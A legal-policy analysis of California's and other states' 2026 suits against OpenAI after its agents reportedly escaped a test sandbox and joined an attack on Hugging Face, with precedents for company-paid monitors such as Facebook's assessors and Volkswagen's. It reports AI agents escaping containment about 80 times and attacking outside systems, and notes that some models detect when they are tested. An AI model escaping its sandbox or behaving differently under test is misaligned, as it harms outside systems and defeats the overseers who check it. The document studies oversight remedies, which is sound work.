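According to IBTimes UK, the state is seeking injunctions, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, disgorgement and civil penalties. The complaint's title also lists abatement. NPR reports that the state wants "monetary damages" too, but neither the title nor IBTimes UK's list includes them, and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide for damages. Hugging Face would therefore need its own lawsuit to recover what it spent on containment.

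Press accounts of the suit do not mention an outside monitor or a fund. A judge might still order either, since the state has asked for abatement and "other equitable relief", a term that covers many kinds of orders tailored to a case.

| Remedy | What it could pay for | What it would leave unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Better sandboxes, monitoring, possibly an external audit | Costs that others have already paid |
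| Abatement | Finding and removing a continuing hazard | Costs that others have already paid |
| Restitution | Refunds to customers | Victims who bought nothing from the developer |
| Disgorgement | A state fund for victims of consumer fraud | The auditor |
| Civil penalty | State and county enforcement of consumer law | The auditor and the victims |

### Orders to act, and people to check them

An injunction can cost a developer a lot even if the court awards no money to anyone. California's suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A court order would also stop OpenAI from cutting its existing spending on monitoring when public attention fades.

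California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge make any order necessary to prevent an unlawful practice. In 1992 a state appeals court upheld an order requiring warnings from a dairy that had falsely advertised its raw milk as safe. A judge could similarly make a developer correct a false claim about its sandbox and pay for an external audit before making another claim about it.

Courts have imposed outside monitors on companies that did not want them. In 2013 a federal judge in New York found that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books. The judge appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor Apple's compliance with antitrust law at the company's expense. Apple objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and his bill of $138,432 for the first two weeks. It also tried to have him removed, but an appeals court refused in 2015. Apple paid for two years of monitoring, which the judge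 ordered only after it lost at trial.

A judge who needs technical help during a case can appoint a neutral expert. In California, the judge sets the expert's fee and decides how the parties share it. The judge can also send certain questions, such as a dispute about documents, to a referee whom the parties pay. Federal courts use "special masters" for similar work. When they divide the bill, they consider which party did more to make the master necessary, so a developer that had lost the relevant logs could expect to pay most of it.

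These appointments can fund much of the work of an external audit. An expert could reproduce an agent's escape, search the logs and report to the judge. But the expert investigates only what the lawsuit is about, so an appointment in California's case might reveal nothing about, say, OpenAI's tests for biological weapons.

A judge normally won't issue an injunction against conduct that has stopped unless it is likely to happen again. OpenAI will point to the safeguards it has added since July, and Bonta will point to the number of times the company has lost control of its agents.

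### Refunds and profits

Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law returns money to the people who paid it. Suppose a developer falsely claimed to test its models securely, and a million Californians each paid it $20 a month for a year to use its chatbot. They paid $240 million in total, but most of them probably got a chatbot that worked. If the judge found that the promise of secure testing accounted for 2% of the price, refunds would total $4.8 million, or $4.80 per customer. A company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing, because it had not paid the developer.

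Disgorgement is meant to take the wrongdoer's gains, whoever they came from. California's Supreme Court limited it in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), ruling that a private party suing under the Unfair Competition Law could recover only money in which it had an ownership interest. A 2023 state law gave the Attorney General a broader right to seek disgorgement. Money recovered this way goes into a fund for victims of consumer fraud, so it wouldn't pay for an audit unless the legislature changed the fund's purpose.

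In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that disgorgement (giving up money gained through wrongdoing) under federal securities law can't exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and must generally go to victims. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sued a couple who raised nearly $27 million for a cancer treatment centre and misused much of it. A lower court had ordered them to give up almost the whole sum without deducting business expenses. The Supreme Court's ruling interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't bind a California judge applying state law, but OpenAI's lawyers could still cite its reasoning.

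Net profit is an awkward measure of what an AI developer gained from a false claim. A developer that takes in $40 billion and spends $45 billion has no overall profit to give up, however much the claim helped its sales. The state could instead try to measure the expense that the developer avoided. If the developer falsely claimed to run a monitoring system that would have cost $50 million, a judge might treat the $50 million as its gain. The state would have to prove that figure, and the developer has most of the evidence.

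### Eighty incidents or a million users

California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the maximum would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is about 6% of the likely cost of the computing OpenAI used to search its logs after the Hugging Face attack. But the law doesn't define a violation, and other ways of counting violations give very different results.

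| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75m | $3.5m |
| A user who saw a misleading claim (invented number) | 1,000,000 | $2.5bn | $5bn |

California courts have previously counted violations by the size of the audience for misleading statements. Johnson & Johnson sold pelvic mesh implants in the state with misleading information about their risks. In 2020, a trial judge counted about 275,000 violations of two consumer laws, based largely on how many misleading communications the company had circulated. At $1,250 per violation, the penalty was $344 million. An appeals court reduced it to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what the company's salespeople told doctors in conversation.

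The state would need similar evidence against OpenAI. A technical post about sandboxes might have had a few thousand readers, and it can't have misled the rest of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The state would have a better argument for a large count if OpenAI had put the assurance on a sign-up page. The state would also have to decide whether to count each reader once or once for each misleading statement.

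Counting losses of control is also difficult because the state would have to show why each one was an unlawful or unfair practice. Some may have involved no misleading statement and no harm to outsiders, and IBTimes UK notes that they are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The judge can also set a penalty far below the maximum, after considering how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much the defendant owns. A defendant could challenge a multibillion-dollar penalty as an unconstitutionally excessive fine. In the earlier example, lying stayed profitable unless the developer faced a payment of more than $200 million. To reach $200 million against a single defendant at the maximum rate, California would need 80,000 violations. It could reach that number by counting each reader of the false claim as a violation, but not by counting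 each escape.

If the Attorney General wins, the state and the county where the suit was filed share the penalty and use it to enforce consumer protection laws. The money could pay for the next investigation of a developer, but it isn't reserved for AI cases.

### The lead-paint fund

Among these remedies, abatement comes closest to a cleanup charge. California's best-known example is *People v. ConAgra*, a case about lead paint, which can poison children who swallow its flakes or dust. Santa Clara County sued several manufacturers in 2000, and nine other local governments later joined. They argued that old lead paint in people's homes was a public nuisance and that the companies had helped create it by promoting lead paint for interior use.

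After a trial without a jury in 2013, the judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund. A state lead-poisoning programme was to distribute the money to the ten cities and counties, which would find and remove hazards inside homes. Anything left after four years would go back to the companies.

The companies argued that the fund amounted to damages. The appeals court disagreed in 2017, because damages compensate for past harm, while the fund would pay only to remove hazards that still existed. It could not reimburse anyone for paint already removed. But the court found too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, so it limited the fund to homes built before 1951 and told the trial judge to recalculate the sum.

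| Stage of the lead-paint case | Sum |
|---|---|
| Trial judgment, 2014 | $1.15bn |
| Recalculation after the appeal, 2018 | $409m |
| Settlement, 2019 | $305m |

The companies eventually agreed to pay 27% of the original sum, without admitting liability, 19 years after the suit began.

The case is relevant to false safety claims because the companies' liability depended on what they had promoted and what they knew. The companies argued that their advertising was protected speech. The appeals court held that advertising lead paint for interiors implied that it was safe there, and because the companies knew it wasn't, the advertising was misleading and unprotected. An AI developer might likewise imply that its tests are safe without saying so. But the court required actual knowledge of the hazard, so liability would again depend largely on who at OpenAI understood the warning signs in late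 May.

An abatement fund for an AI escape could pay investigators to search outside systems for programs the agents left behind, warn the owners and replace stolen passwords. It might also pay for an audit of the sandbox, since somebody has to find a hazard before removing it. It could not repay Hugging Face for the work its staff did in July. The state would also have to show that a hazard remained. That may be harder than with old paint, which stays on a wall until somebody removes it, because a developer can rebuild a sandbox before the trial starts.

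### When nuisance law stretches too far

Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar use of nuisance law in 2021. The state had sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of prescription opioids, and in 2019 a trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million for one year of a plan to deal with addiction. The Supreme Court threw out the order by five votes to one, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling lawful medicines. The majority gave three main reasons: the harm did not involve a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or river; the company had no control over the drugs after selling them; and the company could have faced liability indefinitely.

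California's courts aren't bound by that decision, and they interpret nuisance more broadly. The argument about control is also much weaker in OpenAI's case, because its agents were running on its own computers during its own tests. OpenAI is more like the owner of a factory whose chemicals escape. A developer would be closer to the opioid maker if it released a model for anyone to run, and somebody downloaded it and used it to attack a hospital.

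The worry about unlimited liability is harder to answer. Almost every business depends on computers, and a judge who treated every risk to computers as a public nuisance could set AI policy one lawsuit at a time. A narrow order would make this less likely. It could cover a particular test environment and the outside systems its agents had reached, and end when an independent expert confirmed the hazard was gone.

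### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls it the first such suit by a state. The state alleges that OpenAI and Altman concealed ChatGPT's dangers, including those to children. Its claims include negligence, defective design and fraudulent misrepresentation, as well as nuisance and deceptive trade practices, so it has more ways than California to seek damages.

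In September Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the orders he wants, including one to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party "guardrails and approval". If the judge granted that order, OpenAI would have a strong reason to pay for the outside review, much as a drug company does when the FDA freezes its applications. The motion would still need to specify who chooses the reviewer and what the reviewer must approve.

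In response to Florida's motion, OpenAI said that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that policies should apply to the whole industry. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* describes two obstacles for Florida. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, and a federal judge had to send it back. The Florida law that the motion cites also makes injunctions effective "throughout the state", but OpenAI trains its models elsewhere.

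Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately in their own courts, but share lawyers and long passages of text. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, especially to parents, while the chatbot encouraged violence, suicide and delusions. They also allege that OpenAI never kept a pledge to devote more of its computing to safety research, though breaking a pledge does not mean it was false when made.

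The eight suits also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa's includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which makes it the closest of the eight to California's case. Iowa's consumer fraud law allows penalties of up to $40,000 per violation, 16 times California's maximum, so counting violations the same way could lead to a much larger total penalty there.

The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge would struggle to enforce that condition, because it is even vaguer than the "reasonable" security required by the order against LabMD.

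Ten states now have cases against OpenAI, each in a different court system. If two courts ordered outside reviews, OpenAI could face two reviewers with different standards and pay twice for much of the same work. The courts could avoid some of this duplication by accepting one reviewer's evidence, but a judge in one state doesn't have to follow the plan of a judge in another.

### The nonprofits' suit

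Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* identifies the nonprofits as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. The nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

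The nonprofits base their case on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic as telling investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, no order to pay afterwards could deal with the worst outcomes, which is a serious argument for acting in advance. But it doesn't show that anyone made a false safety claim, and a company that warns people of a danger has a better defence against a charge of hiding it.

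Like Bonta, the nonprofits use the Unfair Competition Law, but private parties can't collect penalties under it. They also have to show that the conduct cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for campaigning groups in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to Aetna's policy. Work done for the lawsuit doesn't count, so the four groups will need evidence of other spending caused by the AI companies.

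A temporary freeze could be too expensive for the nonprofits even if a judge agreed with their case. In California, a private party that wins a preliminary injunction usually has to post security for the losses the other side would suffer if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. For five of the world's richest AI developers, those losses could run into billions of dollars. The state doesn't have to post security. But if the nonprofits won at trial, the judge could make the companies pay the nonprofits' legal fees because the case enforced an important public right. California's attorney general normally can't recover legal fees that way.

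### Why the money arrives late

California only has to meet the ordinary civil standard of proof. A judge rather than a jury will probably decide the case, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that there is no right to a jury when the government sues under the Unfair Competition Law, even if it seeks penalties. That should save time, but the state must still prove what OpenAI told the public, what was true at the time, and how its testing endangered outsiders.

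The lawsuit lets Bonta question employees under oath and ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over logs that it withheld from his investigation. OpenAI would normally pay to find and produce them, although California law can make the party requesting data pay to convert it into a usable form. This evidence could amount to a partial audit at OpenAI's expense. The public would see some of it at a trial, but judges can seal trade secrets and security details, and much of it might stay private if the parties settled first.

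A court can move fast when it considers the danger urgent. If the state shows that it will probably win, a California judge starts by presuming that the danger to the public outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the company. The state and three cities sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 for treating drivers as independent contractors, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction in August. But the order did not take effect during the appeal, which the companies lost in October. In November they won a ballot measure that changed the law.

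An AI developer could gain similar delays. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a party to act, but usually not one that only forbids something. An order to stop testing in an unsafe sandbox could therefore take effect immediately, while an order to hire and pay an auditor waited for the appeal. A state that needed the audit quickly might do better to ask for a ban on testing until an auditor had approved the sandbox, although OpenAI would argue that this was really an order to hire one.

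A company can also delay paying a money judgment while it appeals, but it usually has to post a bond of at least one and a half times the judgment. The bond protects the state if the company fails during the appeal. If the company fails before there is a judgment, the state has to make its claim alongside the other creditors.

Appeals in these cases are likely because much of the law is new. Private suits over ChatGPT, which a San Francisco court began coordinating in February, raise the questions of whether a chatbot is a product or a service and whether the Constitution protects its output as speech. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that those questions will reach appeals courts before the end of the decade. California's claims about testing avoid some of those questions because no user asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but there are few direct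 precedents for such claims.

Judges also have less technical knowledge than the companies in front of them. Each side hires experts, and a judge who can't run the model has to decide between their explanations. A neutral expert helps, but may come from the same small group of evaluators that developers use. OpenAI may have replaced both the sandbox and the models that escaped from it by the time the final order is upheld on appeal. The parties can ask the judge to update the order, but this means more hearings.

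### Regulators and courts compared

A legislature deciding where to put the power to charge a developer has to trade a regulator's speed against a court's flexibility.

| | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Has only the powers in its statute, but can often act without waiting for harm or a lawsuit | Can design an order for the case, but only against the parties before it and only on a recognised legal claim |
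| Speed | Britain's FCA can require a review at once; an American agency may spend years contesting a fine | Can issue a preliminary injunction within months; the lead-paint case took 19 years |
| Proof | Varies from none, for an FCA review, to a full lawsuit, for an FTC civil penalty | Usually requires proof that the claim is more likely true than false; a preliminary injunction requires a probable case |
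| Use of the money | Fees can pay for supervision and reviews; US federal fines normally go to the Treasury | Abatement pays for removing a hazard, restitution goes to customers, and penalties go to the state |
| Enforcement | Can withhold an approval where the law requires one; otherwise often needs a court | Can punish disobedience as contempt and seize assets, subject to delays on appeal |

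## Settlements that make a company pay for its own monitor

An agency that can't bill a company for an audit can still ask the company to agree to one. A member of the public urged the FTC to fine Facebook for misleading users about privacy. The FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek a civil penalty for the violations in its complaint, but that Facebook had agreed to obtain outside privacy audits every two years for 20 years.

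Companies accept such terms because they end the case. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of losing a lawsuit, a loss would cost it $1 billion, and the trial would cost $50 million in legal fees. Fighting the case would cost it $350 million on average. Settling would cost it $160 million, with $100 million going to the state and $60 million to a monitor, and its executives would not have to testify in public.

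A settlement can also provide more than a federal court could order after a trial. The US Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that federal courts may approve such settlements because the duties come from the parties' agreement. But an agency has to give up claims in return for any concessions, and an agency with a weak case has little to trade.

### From selection to the last invoice

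Most monitorships roughly follow the US Justice Department's procedure for criminal cases. The company usually proposes three candidates, and the department picks one or asks for more names. The company also promises not to hire the monitor for some years afterwards. In an AI case, the agency would need to check whether a candidate works for a rival developer or depends on the company for access to its models.

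The settlement defines the scope of the monitor's work. For a false claim about a sandbox, that should include the test environments, the monitoring tools and the accuracy of the developer's public statements about both. The settlement should also specify whether the monitor can examine contractors, subsidiaries and models used only internally. A monitor who finds a serious problem outside the scope may have no right to pursue it.

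Next, the monitor writes a work plan listing the documents, interviews and tests for the first review. The company and the agency comment on it, and the agency normally settles disagreements. The plan comes with a budget. Fifteen specialists working 1,600 hours a year at $700 an hour would cost $16.8 million. Computing would add $3.2 million, bringing the annual bill to $20 million. Over three years, that would total the $60 million in the example.

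The company has to give the monitor access to its records and staff, although it can usually withhold confidential legal advice. A monitor of an AI developer would also need to run the models and read the raw logs, because the developer's summary may leave out important incidents.

After the first review, the monitor sends the company and the agency a report with recommendations. The company adopts each recommendation or proposes another way to achieve the same result. In follow-up reviews, the monitor checks whether the changes work, and at the end either certifies the company's compliance programme or declines to.

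The settlement should specify who decides fee disputes, because they are common. Apple took its complaints about its monitor's fees to the judge, but a settlement can require that complaints go to the agency first. During a dispute, the company should have to pay the undisputed part of the bill. Otherwise it could slow an unwelcome investigation by questioning every invoice.

The agency can usually end a monitorship early if the company has improved, or extend it if the company hasn't. If the company stops paying, a judge can hold it in contempt when the settlement is a court order, the FTC can seek civil penalties when it is an FTC order, and prosecutors can revive a criminal charge they had agreed to suspend. These penalties won't get the monitor paid if the company has run out of money, so a developer could deposit six months of fees, or $10 million in the example, with a third party at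 the start.

### What Facebook's first assessor missed

The FTC's case against Facebook concerned false claims about a technical safeguard. According to the complaint in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, Facebook told users that they could restrict their profile information to "Only Friends", but in many instances apps that those friends used could still access it. Facebook settled, and the 2012 order required a privacy programme and an outside assessor to check it. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as the assessor.

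PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working with "sufficient effectiveness". Facebook had learned in late 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. The breach affected 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018), the privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's assessment. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* noted that outsiders did not know whether Facebook had told PwC about the breach.

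Letters to the FTC show how an assessor can do the agreed work and still miss such a problem. Facebook (2015) explained that its privacy programme consisted of nine "assertions" supported by 61 controls. PwC tested those controls, so it could easily miss a danger that Facebook had not designed a control for.

The FTC had doubts about the scope at the time. In June 2015 it asked how PwC had dealt with companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", rather than to the FTC. It said it had excluded affiliates that still operated independently because the order covered only Facebook, but had tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them. Emails obtained by EPIC show that the agency raised similar concerns about the 2017 assessment, when the order had been in force for almost five years.

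In July 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users again and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order, without admitting or denying the allegations. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out the new terms.

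| Weakness under the first order | Term in the second order |
|---|---|
| PwC treated Facebook as its client | A committee of independent directors must approve hiring or removing the assessor, and meets the assessor without managers present |
| PwC left out affiliates that operated independently | The assessment covers WhatsApp, and Facebook must control the risks of sharing data with other affiliates |
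| Facebook may not have told PwC about Cambridge Analytica | Facebook must disclose all material facts, and report misuse of 500 or more users' data by outside apps within 30 days |
| PwC tested the controls that Facebook had designed | The assessor must look for gaps, identify its evidence and not rely mainly on managers' assurances |

Facebook still selects the assessor, but an FTC official can reject its choice. The order requires Facebook to "obtain" the assessments, so it must pay for them, and the assessment terms set no hourly rate or budget. The assessor must keep its documents for five years and hand them to the FTC within ten days of a request, and can't withhold them by claiming that they are confidential.

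### What the second assessor found

The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, was more critical. In May 2023 the FTC told Meta (formerly Facebook) to explain why the agency should not tighten the order again. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* said that the assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme, and alleged that these posed substantial risks to the public. Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, confirmed that the agency's case against Meta relied partly on the findings of the assessor, which Meta was paying.

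Meta rejected the allegations and said the current assessment had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours, according to the Dallas Express. Meta's figure may include work by its own staff. At 1,600 hours a year, it equals a year's work for 125 people. If an outside firm had done all of it at an assumed $300 an hour, the bill would have been $60 million.

The FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing new or modified products until an independent assessor had confirmed that its privacy programme was sound, according to Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023). A similar term for an AI developer would give its monitor real power, since delaying a model costs far more than a monitor's fee. But the proposal met long resistance, and the FTC was still ruling on its authority to modify its order against Meta in January 2025, 20 months after making the proposal, according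 to the case timeline in its *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* calls the 2020 restrictions ineffective. If the FTC's allegations are right, the restrictions did fail to make Meta comply. They seem to have been better at detecting problems, since the second assessor reported some that the FTC could act on. The comparison with the first assessment is only suggestive, because the assessor, the terms and Meta's business all changed between the two, and the second programme gave an assessor many more duties to check.

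### Volkswagen's monitor

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges, agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and accepted a monitor for three years at its own expense.

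The monitor was Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general. He also served as the auditor under a separate civil settlement with the federal government and California. That settlement required Volkswagen to separate the staff who develop cars from those who test them for certification, protect whistleblowers, and have an outside firm measure emissions from cars on the road. The road tests are the most useful precedent for AI. Volkswagen had deceived regulators by making cars behave differently under test, and some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. A monitor who checked only policies and training records would not find out whether a product behaves differently under test.

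In September 2020 Thompson certified that Volkswagen had designed and put in place a programme to prevent and detect fraud and breaches of environmental law. The certificate covered the company's systems and could not guarantee its future conduct. Volkswagen published the auditor's annual reports under the civil settlement, but the reports to prosecutors stayed confidential. Volkswagen does not appear to have published the total cost of the monitorship, so it is impossible to say whether the reforms were worth the money.

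### Meta's 2026 settlement

Meta's settlement with the states over children's safety is the most recent large example. California's attorney general, who is now suing OpenAI, helped negotiate it. The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the parties settled eight days later. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

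Under its settlement over teen social media use, Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable duties and payments. It must also limit teenagers' use of its platforms, improve its age checks and accept an independent auditor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must both approve the auditor, so either side can reject a candidate it thinks favors the other.

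The settlement gives the auditor access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications. The auditor can take concerns directly to the states. If it finds a "material weakness", Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the company doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see the data.

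The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says Meta "will bring on" the auditor. This implies that Meta pays, but the announcement gives no fee, budget or procedure for disputes. An AI settlement should state all three in its published terms.

The settlement also bans Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. According to the National Law Review, the attorneys general can enforce this ban directly, without proving a separate violation of consumer protection law. If an AI developer were bound by the same term and made another false claim about a sandbox, the state could return to the judge who approved the settlement rather than start a new case, and the auditor might already have the evidence.

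Judges review these agreements, but not closely. According to the parties' *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), a settlement must be "fair, reasonable and equitable", consistent with the law and public policy, and within the general scope of the case. The motion cites years of litigation and more than two years of settlement talks as signs of fairness. Its summary of the main terms mentions the time limits, age checks, parental tools and payments, but not the auditor. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement within hours. She had overseen the litigation for years, but the speed suggests that anyone who wants a stronger auditor has to get the parties to write one into the settlement.

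Through negotiation, the states got an independent auditor to oversee Meta's compliance. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, cites the auditor as an example of enforcement terms that New Mexico could not get in the court order it won against Meta earlier in August.

Taxpayers may bear part of the cost. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the states must identify at least half of Meta's payments as restitution and remediation for tax purposes. US companies can generally deduct such payments, but not fines, from their taxable income. If Meta deducted half of the guaranteed $12 billion at the federal rate of 21%, it would save about $1.3 billion in tax. The states could have asked for terms that ruled out a deduction, but Meta would probably have wanted to pay less in return.

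### The Justice Department's limits on monitors

In May 2025, Matthew Galeotti, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, issued a policy that made monitors harder to impose and cheaper to keep. Prosecutors must consider whether the company is likely to commit serious crimes again, whether another regulator already supervises it, and how good its compliance programme has become. They should require a monitor only if the benefits outweigh the cost and the burden on the company.

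If prosecutors appoint a monitor, they cap the monitor's hourly rates and approve a budget for each review, which the monitor needs permission to exceed. The monitor, the company and the department meet at least twice a year, partly so the company can raise concerns about scope and cost. The total cost should be proportionate to the offence, the profits from it and the company's size.

These controls address the reasonable complaint that a monitor who charges by the hour and decides how much work is necessary has a reason to find more of it. But a strict budget suits a predictable job, such as checking training records, better than a search for unknown routes out of a sandbox. If an AI developer's monitor found signs of a new escape in the last month of its budget, it would need a quick way to get more money, and the company should not be able to delay the request.

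The policy covers the Criminal Division's own cases and does not bind the FTC or state attorneys general, but it shows how quickly support for monitors can change. The department also reviewed its existing monitorships and ended some early, including those at the mining company Glencore. It had charged Boeing with deceiving the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX. In that case, it dropped its demand for an independent monitor and accepted a compliance consultant whom Boeing would hire. A judge criticised that agreement in November 2025 but dismissed the charge.

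### OpenAI's memorandum with California

California already had an agreement with OpenAI before it sued the company. Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, charity law gave the state's attorney general a say when OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a for-profit company. In October 2025 he agreed not to object, on conditions set out in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

Under the memorandum, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company. It must also staff and fund its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model. The Foundation had a year to appoint one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign website, says the Foundation met that condition about six weeks early, when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. Nine of the Foundation's 11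 directors still sit on both boards.

The memorandum does not appear to make OpenAI pay for any outside check. The committee's members are directors of the Foundation, which owns part of the company and gains when the company grows. They can question managers and ask for evidence, but they are not independent auditors. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that critics doubt whether the committee has enough resources. The website is not neutral, but the agents' escape in July 2026 at least shows that the committee did not prevent a serious failure of containment.

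The attorney general had considerable leverage in 2025 because OpenAI needed the reorganisation to raise money. He used that leverage mainly to protect the nonprofit's control and mission. A clause requiring a monitor might have given his office an independent account of the July attack without a long argument over subpoenas. If California's present lawsuit ends in a settlement, he will have another chance to ask for a monitor. OpenAI might find it hard to refuse on principle, since it has urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

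### Do monitors work?

Critics say a monitor can become too close to the company that pays it. PwC's description of Facebook as "our client" supports this concern. Monitors also tend to be former prosecutors or partners in large firms, who may hope other companies will nominate them later. But Protiviti was also paid by the company it assessed, and its findings helped the FTC bring a new case. The two assessments suggest that the terms of the appointment matter at least as much as who pays.

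Keeping monitors' reports secret is harder to defend. In 2012 the bank HSBC agreed to a monitor to settle charges that included letting drug cartels launder money through it. A customer later asked a court to release the monitor's report, and a judge agreed to publish a redacted version, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2017 and the report stayed sealed. Prosecutors and companies argue that staff speak more freely in confidence, and that a published list of weaknesses would help criminals. These are good reasons to withhold the details of an unrepaired sandbox, but not to withhold whether the developer's public claims about it were true. A settlement could require the monitor to publish its own summary, including whether those claims were true, and to release technical details once the developer has fixed the flaw.

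The complaint that monitors cost a lot and change little is the hardest to assess. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its agreements to defer or drop prosecutions, many of which included monitors, were effective. Better evidence has been slow to appear. Companies given monitors have usually behaved worse before the appointment than companies without them, so simply comparing the two groups' later offences would make monitors look less effective than they are. A company that commits no further offence might have reformed because of the monitor, the fine or a new chief executive. Confidential reports and undisclosed fees make it hard for researchers to separate these explanations.

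Facebook's first assessor missed a major breach and its second found serious gaps, while Volkswagen finished its monitorship with a certificate. These few cases can't show whether such monitors work. An AI settlement could produce better evidence at little extra cost by requiring the monitor to stage its own unannounced escape attempts and publish how many the developer detected and how long it took. If the developer caught three out of ten in the first year and nine out of ten equally difficult attempts in the third, the public would know that its containment had improved, though not how much of the improvement was due to the monitor.
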